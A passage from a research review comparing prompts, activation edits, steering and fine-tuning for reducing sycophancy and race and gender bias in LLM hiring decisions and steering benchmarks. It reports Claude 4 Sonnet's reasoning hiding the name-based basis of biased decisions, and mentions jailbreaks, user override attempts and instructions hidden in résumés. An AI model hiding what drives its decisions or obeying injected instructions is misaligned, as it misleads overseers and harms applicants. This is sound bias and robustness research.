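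Consistency training can also act on the model's internal vectors. Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two versions in 2025, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Their activation consistency training changes the weights until the residual stream for the prompt with the remark resembles the one for the plain prompt:

$$\left\lVert h(x^{+})-h(x)\right\rVert^{2}.$$

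Here $h$ stands for the vectors at the tokens that the two prompts share, and the training holds $h(x)$ fixed as the target. The goal resembles activation patching, except that the trained model reaches the clean state without a second run. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on internal vectors and training on responses reduced sycophancy equally well. For sycophancy, access to the model's internals therefore brought no visible gain over a method that a customer of a tuning service could use. Training on responses was better against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) returns to the comparison between outputs and internal layers.

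Both versions teach the model to respond as if the remark were absent, so the user doesn't have to find and delete it in every prompt. But they share deletion's main fault, because the training target is the same whether the user is right or wrong. A developer who wants the model to keep learning from users would have to add examples in which the user supplies real evidence, and train the model towards the answer that the evidence supports.

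## Internal edits against anti-bias prompts in simulated hiring and admissions

The strongest published case for internal edits over prompting comes from simulated decisions about job and university applicants. These edits change directions in the residual stream rather than single attention heads, so their success is evidence for internal edits in general, not for the value of locating heads.

Over-correction is also less of a risk here than with sycophancy, because any influence of an applicant's race or gender counts as an error in these experiments.

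### Paired résumés

The researchers give a model two copies of the same application that differ only in a signal of race or gender, usually the name. If the model accepts one copy and rejects the other, the signal caused the different decisions. Economists developed this design to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

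Only pairs with different decisions contribute to the measured gap. If the model favours the White-named copy in $b$ pairs and the Black-named copy in $c$ pairs, out of $n$ pairs in all, then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 24,024 pairs, the decision favoured only the White name in 953 pairs ($b$) and only the other name in 443 ($c$), a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. The name changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs, but many of these changes cancelled out, so the gap understates how often the decision depended arbitrarily on the name.

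The design isolates the effect of the signal but is somewhat less realistic. *PopResume* (2026) argues that inserting a name by hand breaks the links in real populations between race or gender and the rest of a résumé. A paired test can't detect bias in a model that treats otherwise identical résumés equally but penalises traits more common in one group, such as a certain kind of job history.

### A learned race subspace in two small models

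In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B on short invented profiles. Each profile had a name, which the researchers varied to suggest an Asian, Black, Latino or White applicant. University applicants also had a grade average, a number of student clubs and a number of strong recommendation letters, while job applicants had years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals. The models answered yes or no for each profile.

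Their bias score is the standard deviation of the decision across the four races, averaged over $N$ profiles:

$$\text{BiasScore}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_{r}\big(D(q_i,r)\big).$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the model accepts the qualifications $q_i$ under a name of race $r$, and 0 if it rejects them. A profile that the model accepts for two races and rejects for the other two scores 50, the maximum, and a three-to-one split scores 43. So Gemma's score of 13.5 in admissions means that the name changed the outcome for roughly 27% to 31% of profiles.

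Nguyen and Tan added one of six fairness instructions to the prompt. Three of the six were the same sentence with one, two or four uses of "very". The table shows the results of these prompts and of the internal edits for Gemma, with changes in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

| Correction in Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: change in acceptance | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: change in acceptance |
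|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 0 | 8.6 | 0 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 19.6 | −25 | 20.3 | −20 |
| The same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 | 20.6 | −36 |
| "It is very important" that demographics have no influence | 5.5 | −52 | 0 | −64 |
| No support for affirmative action | 0 | −55 | 0 | −64 |
| Race subspace averaged | 5.8 | +5 | 5.3 | +2 |
| Race subspace removed | 2.6 | +8 | 0 | −64 |
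| Random subspace removed | 0 | −55 | 0 | −64 |

The two plain requests not to discriminate raised the bias score by 45% and 70% in admissions and by about 140% in hiring. The other instructions lowered it, but mostly because they made Gemma reject almost everyone, and a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score of zero. Most of the instructions made LLaMA accept nearly every applicant instead.

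The internal edit relies on distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace to carry the information about race:

1. Take two profiles with different names and qualifications, a source and a target.
2. Ask the model what it would decide about the target's qualifications under the source's name. This answer is the training goal.
3. Run the model on the target, but replace the part of its residual stream that lies in a candidate subspace $R$ with the same part from the source.
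4. Adjust $R$ until the swap produces the answer from step 2 as often as possible.

If $P_R$ projects a vector onto the subspace and $P_R^{\perp}$ onto everything outside it, the swap is

$$h'=P_R^{\perp}\,h(\text{target})+P_R\,h(\text{source}).$$

In Gemma, the swap at the last token of the prompt produced the intended answer in up to 85% of test cases. To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part in $R$ with its average over applicants of all races, so that every applicant had the same value there. This cut the bias score by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, and changed the overall acceptance rate by at most five percentage points.

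Outcomes were still unequal after the edit, however. Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants before it, and 57.5% and 63% afterwards, so the gap shrank but reversed. In LLaMA, averaging cut the admissions score by a third but made hiring worse. The share of Asian applicants hired fell from 83% to 20%, while the share of White applicants hired rose from 50% to 84.5%.

The "race subspace" is also large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contains much besides race. Removing a random subspace of that size made Gemma reject everyone. Since Gemma no longer distinguished between applicants, this control provides little evidence about where Gemma represents race. A closer control would have averaged a random subspace over applicants instead of removing it, but Nguyen and Tan did not report one.

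The subspace learned for admissions also worked for hiring, where it lowered the bias score by 63%. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. A user would therefore have to relearn the subspace after changing the layout. The prompts that the edit is supposed to replace are also sensitive to such changes.

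Two features of the experiment also put prompting at a disadvantage. Nguyen and Tan searched for base prompts that produced bias, because they wanted to study how it arises, and they mention that some wordings produced none. Changing the base prompt may therefore have been an effective correction itself. The prompts also made it hard to choose a sensible acceptance rate. Gemma's admissions prompt describes a university that admits 1% of applicants, yet the model admitted 55%. With the "very important" instruction, it admitted about 4%, which is closer to the stated 1%. A researcher with the output probabilities could have lowered the cut-off for "yes" until the acceptance rate returned to 55%, and then measured the gap. Without this step, the results don't show whether the instruction made the model's ranking of applicants fairer.

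### Prompts that work until the job is described

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used larger models and real résumés from the information technology sector. Their four anti-bias instructions were a short reminder that discrimination is illegal; a prohibition, from earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues, on discriminating either against or in favour of disadvantaged groups; a request that the model check its assessment for hidden assumptions; and a long statement of fairness principles.

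When the prompt contained little more than the résumé, all four instructions left almost no racial gap in most models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company name, the job location and text about company culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The gaps returned, with Black candidates favoured over White candidates and women over men.

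The largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and it reached 15 with one of them. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting them from the prompt made little difference in the three commercial models they tested. A description of Palantir, used for a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction.

### Affine concept editing

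Their internal edit uses affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral point between two groups. It has four steps at each layer:

1. Run the model on a separate set of synthetic decisions and average its activations for each group, which gives $r_{+}$ and $r_{-}$ (for example, for White-associated and Black-associated names).
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that activation, and scale the vector to length one. The result is the direction $u$.
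3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction:
$$b=\tfrac12\big(\langle r_{+},u\rangle+\langle r_{-},u\rangle\big).$$
4. While the model reads an application, set the position of every activation $v$ along $u$ to that midpoint:
$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)u_d,\qquad d\in\{\text{race},\text{gender}\}.$$

Suppose the White-associated prompts average 5 along the race direction and the Black-associated ones average 1. The midpoint is 3. An activation at 4.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 0 moves up by 3, so both end at 3 and no longer differ along this direction. (If the race and gender directions overlap, correcting one also shifts the other slightly, and the result misses the midpoints by a small amount.)

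Removing the direction would set both activations to 0, which is outside the usual range in this example. In preliminary tests, removal worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint version, which Karvonen and Marks applied at every layer and token, worked in all four open models.

The table shows the racial gap in interview rates, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for Black candidates. For each model, the last two columns use the instruction that left the smallest gap before the edit.

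| Model | Simple test, average | Meta, average | Meta, average with edit | Meta, best instruction | Same instruction with edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.2 | −2.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

With General Motors' description and the top-10% rule, the average gaps were 2.5 to 5.7 points without the edit and at most 0.6 points with it. The edit took its directions from short synthetic decisions but still worked on long, real résumés, so it transferred to a new setting much better than Nguyen and Tan's did. This may be because Karvonen and Marks used one direction per attribute instead of a 500-dimensional subspace, but their models were also about five to ten times larger.

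Karvonen and Marks state that the remaining bias is always below 2.5%, which is true of the averages, where gaps in opposite directions cancel. With single instructions, the largest remaining racial gap on Meta's description was 3.2 points, in Mistral, and the largest gender gap was 5.4 points, in Gemma-3 12B. The edit had widened that gender gap from 3.6 points. Each figure is based on 222 pairs, so a gap of 3.2 points is a net difference of seven decisions, and some of the remaining gaps may be due to chance.

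The loss of general ability varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models would interview. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B invited 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67% after it. Correcting the bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main reason for such changes, can't fully explain this increase, because raising White candidates' rate to that of Black candidates would have added only about five points to the overall rate. The rate for Black candidates also rose, from 59% to 67%. In Mistral, the rate for Black candidates fell to about the level for White candidates. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust the cut-off after the edit.

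### Whether a better prompt would have closed the gap

Averaging over four instructions understates what prompting can do, because an employer would use the best one. But even compared with the best instruction, the edit keeps its advantage in most cases. On Meta's description, the best instruction left gaps of 2.8 to 7.2 points in three of the four models, and adding the edit to that instruction reduced all three. The best instruction was enough by itself only in Gemma-2 27B.

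An employer also has to know in advance which instruction will work best, and the published figures suggest this is difficult. Choosing the best instruction for each model on Meta's description and then using it for General Motors gives an average gap of 5.4 points, slightly worse than the 4.7-point average across all four instructions. The request to check for hidden assumptions worked best in Gemma-3 12B and worst in Mistral. Choosing the instruction on a larger, more varied set of test cases might work better.

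The content of the instructions also matters. The request about hidden assumptions warns against filters that "might disproportionately exclude groups with protected characteristics", which could lead a model to favour those groups. Mistral's gap was 14.9 points with this instruction and 4.1 with the one that forbids discrimination in either direction. But the gap was still 13 points with the long statement of principles, which also warns against favouring any group, so describing the fault to the model did not reliably correct it.

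Karvonen and Marks used an anti-bias instruction in every test, including those with the edit, so their results support adding the edit to an instruction but don't show how the edit performs alone. They also didn't test the company description without an instruction, so it is impossible to tell whether the instructions reduced the gaps, had no effect or increased them.

They also did not report a random control. This matters more for the claim that the edit works by removing information about race and gender than for the practical comparison with prompting.

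### Brief reasoning in commercial models

Karvonen and Marks also asked three commercial models to reason before answering. The table shows the racial gap, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Simple test, direct answer | Meta, direct answer | Meta, brief reasoning | Meta and top-10% rule, brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
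| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

They conclude that reasoning eliminated the bias on Meta's description and that the top-10% rule brought it back. This fits Gemini well, but in GPT-4o reasoning removed less than half of the gap, and the rule then made little difference. Claude's direct answers come from Claude 4 Sonnet and its reasoned ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the change of model may account for part of the improvement.

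A gap in percentage points can also look harmless when a model accepts few candidates. With one of the instructions and the top-10% rule, GPT-4o invited 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates. The gap was 6.3 points, but Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview.

The prompt asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, much less than the step-by-step reasoning that made answers fairer in Han and colleagues' tests. But in one further test with longer reasoning, the bias remained. Claude 4 Sonnet, with its built-in reasoning switched on, still invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the name and found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning, so someone checking the model's explanations for signs of bias would have missed these cases. In one example,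 the model rated the same military experience sufficient for "Tamika Williams" and insufficient for "Todd Baker".

They tested reasoning only on commercial models and the edit only on open ones, so their data can't show whether the edit works better than reasoning, or whether combining them works better than using either alone.

### Deleting the name, and why a college can replace it

Neither pair of researchers tested the obvious alternative of deleting the name and pronouns. When paired applications differ only in these details, deleting them makes the applications identical, so the gap is zero by design and no internal edit could do better on that test. Deletion also leaves the model's knowledge intact and works with commercial models.

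SHIFT, a related interpretability method, uses sparse autoencoders to split activations into more interpretable parts. Similarly, the post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that these autoencoders were unnecessary for removing gender bias on a simple dataset of biographies. It recommends more demanding tests, where the unwanted feature is harder to separate from the useful ones.

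Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to résumés without names. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Deleting names does not remove this signal. With Meta's description, the models favoured graduates of the historically Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points, averaged over the instructions.

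Affine concept editing, with directions learned from names and other explicit signals, reduced the average gap to about one point or less in three models. In Gemma-3 12B, it reversed a gap of 7.6 points to 2.1 points in the other direction, and to 4.5 points with one instruction. These results make racial inference the more likely explanation for the gaps, because a direction learned from other signals of race should have less effect if the colleges' prestige were the main cause. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges may also differ in prestige or in other ways that matter to a model.

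An employer could delete the college as well, but a college can be relevant to a job, and other clues would remain. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that German résumés written by language models contain linguistic signals of gender, which a predictive model can detect without a name. This held for every family of models tested. Deleting explicit details may therefore leave some information about gender behind, though the finding doesn't show that a hiring model would use it.

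The college test is therefore the best reason to prefer an internal edit to deletion, but it would be stronger if it also compared the edit with two other methods. In the first, a model rewrites the résumé in a preliminary call, replacing "Morehouse College" with a neutral description such as "a selective liberal arts college". In the second, a program submits the application with several names or comparable colleges and averages the probabilities of "yes", much as averaging over option orders removes position bias. Averaging would require a few extra calls per candidate but no loss of knowledge.

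Both pairs also left fine-tuning untested, though Karvonen and Marks mention that it might eventually help. Paired résumés would be convenient training data, because a developer could train the model to give both copies the same answer without deciding which candidates deserve an interview. The consistency training that reduced sycophancy works on the same principle. The experiments show that an internal edit can beat a handful of instructions, but without a fine-tuning comparison they don't show that it is the best correction available to someone who has the model's weights.

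### Other evidence on prompts alone

Later work supports the finding that anti-bias prompts are unreliable, with some exceptions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, assess 120 résumés as hiring managers. The models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé and rated the women as better qualified, but mostly recommended paying them less.

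Gerszberg and colleagues tried adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion to the prompt, a request to explain the decision, and both together. None of these consistently reduced the bias. Asking for an explanation made the models stricter, and hiring fell by 15% to 40% depending on the names and the rest of the prompt. However, their bias measure is based on p-values, so it reflects how easily a test can detect a difference rather than how large the difference is. A prompt could therefore halve a gap and still appear to fail.

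*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied a different task, deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was". The researchers measured bias as the difference between how often the model picks an occupation with male and with female pronouns, averaged over 40 occupations. In Llama 3 8B, ordinary debiasing instructions reduced this difference only from 28% to 26%, and prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer raised it slightly.

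Another prompt worked much better, cutting Llama's bias to about 6%. It first replaces gendered terms with neutral placeholders, then asks the question with the original words. Sivakumar and colleagues still conclude that no prompt works consistently, partly because they also judge prompts by the correlation between a model's biases before and after prompting. But that correlation can stay high even if every bias shrinks. In three other models, the same prompt significantly reduced the size of the bias, though the correlation remained strong.

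They also ran a small test of a head edit. In Mistral 7B, replacing the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their averages lowered the bias from 34% to 27%, or by about a fifth. The best prompt in Llama lowered bias by about four fifths. The comparison is rough because the models and question formats differ, but it gives no reason to expect head edits to work better than a well-designed prompt.

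The closest thing to a replication of Karvonen and Marks's audit is Gao and colleagues' test of fourteen models from eight providers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White and male candidates. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

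The gaps run in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found, but the racial gaps are much smaller. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title, a company name and a location, without any text about company culture or any anti-bias instruction. This difference is consistent with the claim that richer descriptions bring out larger gaps, though the two studies also used different models and résumés. It is still unclear how much bias newer models would show under the conditions in which anti-bias prompts failed in 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between prompts and affine concept editing on newer models.

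### Internal differences without unequal decisions

A model can respond internally to an applicant's race or gender without treating applicants differently. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents a person's expertise. They averaged activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average over sentences by self-described beginners.

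Steering along this direction changed decisions in a hiring test adapted from Karvonen and Marks. Gemma-2-2B hired 50% of candidates without steering, 75% when the researchers added the direction and 25% when they subtracted it. When users mentioned their gender, race or income while asking professional questions, this also shifted the activations along the direction, even though race and gender had little effect on the reading level of the answers.

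In the hiring test, Fuentes and Mueller found no significant difference in hiring rates by race or gender. They write in the main text that internal signals relevant to hiring do differ between groups, but in the appendix they report no significant group differences in the expertise scores either. The test is therefore evidence that perceived competence plays a role in hiring decisions, but not that competence scores contain a hidden bias. They propose no correction, so the study doesn't directly test whether an edit works better than a prompt.

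*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), reports a similar contrast for mortgage applications. Gemma-3 12B approved applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names at equal rates, although its activations for the two groups differed. The researchers multiplied the average difference between the groups' activations by 5 to 40 and added it to the residual stream, which reversed nearly all decisions in some conditions. The difference had not produced unequal approvals at its natural size, so the reversals show only its effect when amplified.

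They also found that another language model could rewrite the prompt until Gemma disadvantaged Black applicants, without explicitly asking for biased decisions. This agrees with Karvonen and Marks's finding that a fair result under one prompt may not hold under another. An internal difference can therefore justify testing a model in more settings, but not editing a model whose decisions are already equal, since the edit could remove knowledge or shift acceptance rates without making any decision fairer.

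## Large benchmarks of steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting did worse than an internal edit in the hiring experiments and often did better in the sycophancy experiments, but the two groups of experiments used different models, prompts and measures. A benchmark that runs many methods on the same tasks removes these differences. However, most large steering benchmarks test whether a method can make a model bring up a topic, while correcting a bias means making the model ignore something.

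### AxBench

AxBench appeared in January 2025, and several later benchmarks build on it. In each test, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working an unrelated concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into its reply. The benchmark covers two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two sets of 500 concepts for each. Methods that need training get 72 example replies with the concept and 72 without it.

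The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to express a model's activations as sums of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it.

Another language model rates every reply from 0 to 2 on three points: how clearly it contains the concept ($c$), how well it follows the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean,

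$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}},$$

and it is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

The harmonic mean lowers the scores of strong steering because a reply full of the concept scores 0 if it no longer answers the question. In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), Gemma-2-9B was asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a feature for China amplified, and it recommended the sights of Beijing. The judge gave this reply 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, which gives a harmonic mean of 0, compared with an ordinary average of 1. With a feature for alcohol amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against heavy drinking, and the reply scored 1.5.

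Steering that is too weak to make the concept appear also scores zero, so the strength has to be about right. AxBench uses ten instructions per concept, five to choose the strength and five to compute the final score. The table shows the average over the four sets of concepts.

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
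| LoReFT | Training finds a small adjustable edit to the residual stream at the prompt's tokens, in four layers | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Training changes all the weights (Gemma-2-2B only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Training fits small add-ons to the weight matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one direction to add in one layer | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | The edit adds the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it | 0.239 |
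| Sparse autoencoder | The edit amplifies the feature whose description is the concept | 0.165 |

Prompting had a clear lead on average, but only because of its results on the larger model. In Gemma-2-2B, prompting and LoReFT both scored 0.71. In Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77, probably because the larger model is better at following instructions.

LoReFT is an internal edit, and it beat both forms of fine-tuning, so the benchmark shows that untrained internal edits are weak, not that all internal edits are. Difference-in-means, which supplied the directions for many of the bias experiments, scored about a quarter as high as prompting.

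AxBench's fine-tuning scores may be too low. On one set of concepts for Gemma-2-2B, LoRA scored 0.64 in AxBench, and Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) raised this to 0.72 with more careful training in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same model, above both of AxBench's prompting scores for it (0.70 and 0.73). Fine-tuning therefore ranked low in the original table more because of how AxBench's developers trained it than because of the method's limits.

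### Sparse autoencoders with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was also unfair to sparse autoencoders. A feature's automatic description may be wrong, and steering with a mislabelled feature will then fail however well the feature itself works. They labelled features with the help of human-tagged text instead:

1. Run Gemma-2-9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and record how often each feature is active in each post.
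2. Score how well each feature's activity predicts each of the tags that users gave their posts, such as "baseball".
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that score low on a measure of their effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, amplify each feature and choose its strength separately.

On several forums, the selected features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a large improvement on the original 0.165, but prompting still scored higher. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

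The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and the new scores come from Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, so the tags are probably easier, and LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the tags for which they had found a good feature, but someone who wants to correct a particular bias can't choose the concept.

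The method needs labels, whereas one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders is that they can be trained without them. With 50 or more tagged posts, a researcher could also compute a difference in means or train a probe, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not test these on the same tags. Labelled text for race or gender is easy to produce by swapping names. But a good match between a feature and female names would not show that the feature affects a hiring decision, and the same is true of a probe.

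Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for practical use. They describe it as "*controlled* damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a feature represents.

### Edits trained to match a prompt

Later work has mostly improved steering by training the edit. Wu and colleagues introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS), which trains a direction on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with a concept and one ordinary. Adding the direction should make the reply with the concept more likely than the ordinary one, and removing it should do the opposite. LoReFT trained with RePS scored 0.81 on one set of concepts for Gemma-2-2B, above prompting's 0.73. Prompting kept its lead in the larger models, scoring 1.55 in Gemma-3 27B against 1.27 for the best RePS edit.

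Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used prompting as the model for the edit. They ran a language model on the same reply with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations, which gives the prompt's effect at every token. The effect was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their edit therefore learns where to act:

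$$h'=h+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h+b)\,v.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one token, $v$ is the steering direction, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Theparameters $w$, $b$ and $v$ are trained so that the edited activations resemble those the prompt produces. The strongest form of the edit acts in every layer.

It beat prompting in both AxBench models on the concept sets that Heyman and Vandeputte used, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 in Gemma-2-9B. The gain came from replies that contained more of the concept, but in the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

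Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three personality traits, including sycophancy, and compared the edit with prompting at equal coherence. All three models expressed the traits more strongly with the edit than with prompting, by about one point out of 100 in the two Llama models and by 12 in Qwen 2.5 7B. But the sycophancy edit was meant to make the models more sycophantic, so the result doesn't show that the reverse edit would make a model resist a user's wrong suggestions, or that the model would still accept correct ones.

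The method also depends on a prompt that works. In the trait experiments, Heyman and Vandeputte trained only on replies in which the prompt had produced the trait. A developer who can't find a prompt that removes a bias would have no replies to train the edit on.

Combining steering with prompting worked better than prompting alone on a third test, which checks whether replies follow formatting instructions. Accuracy rose from 86% to 93% for Gemma-2-9B and from 73% to 90% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, but replies became slightly less coherent. Combinations also worked best in the experiments on truthfulness and on questions about two people, though few studies include them.

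The ranking also depends on how specifically a benchmark defines its concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) specifies each personality trait, sentiment or language feature at three levels of detail. Steering matched or beat prompting at the coarsest level, but fell further behind as the target became more specific. Some bias corrections are very specific, such as "ignore the user's opinion but use the user's evidence", which is harder to express as a single steering direction than "be less agreeable".

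### What the score leaves out

AxBench checks only whether a steered reply is relevant and fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and social bias. It compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and averaged eleven kinds of side effect with equal weights.

Any steering method that brought out the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. The table, which covers 50 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, shows part of the reason. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model in a rating from 0 to 2.

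| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept filled in | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Steering that imitates prompts | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

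Heyman and Vandeputte's edit produced the largest gain in the concept rating, but it reduced relevance more than four times as much as the prompt did. Difference-in-means had the smallest effect on the concept and reduced fluency the most. The fixed prompt had less effect than the tailored one and reduced relevance almost three times as much.

The result doesn't show that prompting is best for every purpose. A prompt has no adjustable strength setting, and several trained edits got higher concept ratings than the prompt. The average also depends on how much weight each side effect gets, and some methods beat the prompt on particular measures.

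The side effects of steering can be hard to guess from the target behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects all the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions is symmetric, so it can't predict this asymmetry on its own.

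### Adding a concept and removing an influence

Success on AxBench means that the concept is visible in the reply. Correcting a bias has a different goal. If $x$ is the relevant content of a prompt and $a$ an irrelevant attribute, such as the applicant's name, the correction should make the model's answer $y$ equally likely whatever the attribute:

$$p(y\mid x,a)=p(y\mid x,a')\qquad\text{for all } a,a'.$$

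A single reply can't show whether a model is biased, so a researcher needs paired prompts, as in the hiring experiments. This also makes it harder to collect example replies for training. AxBench can supply 72 replies that mention apple trees, but nothing in an unbiased rejection letter distinguishes it from a biased one.

The difference also affects prompting. A model prompted to "mention apple trees" can follow the instruction directly and check its own text for them. An instruction not to let the applicant's race influence the decision works only if the model can control that influence, which its reasoning may not mention, as with Claude 4 Sonnet in the hiring experiments. AxBench may therefore overstate how well prompting corrects bias.

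AxBench may also exaggerate the harm that internal edits do. Steering has to push activations away from their normal values to add a topic that doesn't belong in the reply. Affine concept editing moves them to the midpoint between two groups, which is often a smaller change. The order of the methods on AxBench and the size of the gaps between them may not carry over to bias.

Suppressing a concept is closer to correcting a bias than inducing one is. Wu and colleagues rewrote instructions to draw out a concept, then tried to keep it out of the reply. They either told the model in the prompt to avoid the concept or edited the model internally by applying the steering vector with a negative strength. For scoring, they replaced the concept rating $c$ with $2-c$ and left the rest of the score unchanged.

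In a second test, with 20 rules such as restrictions on the format of a reply, the user explicitly told the model to disregard its instructions. The table gives the results of both tests. For the two Gemma-2 models, it shows results for the layer where steering worked better.

| Test and method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suppression: prompt | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
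| Ordinary suppression: RePS vector | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| User tries to override: prompt | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| User tries to override: RePS vector | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Prompting was better than steering at ordinary suppression in all four models. When the user tried to override the suppression, steering worked better, by the most in the larger models, which follow the user's instructions as readily as the developer's. But at the other layer that Wu and colleagues tested, steering did worse than prompting in both Gemma-2 models, even against these attempts.

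Internal edits have an advantage over prompting regardless of how well they work on ordinary prompts, because a user can try to override an instruction but has no access to the activations. An employer might value that if applicants hide instructions to the model in their résumés, although the hiring experiments didn't test such an attack.

But a model can suppress a concept in its output and still be influenced by it. A hiring model that answers only "yes" or "no" never mentions race, so it would get a perfect score for suppressing the concept no matter how much it discriminated.

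### Benchmarks that measure social bias

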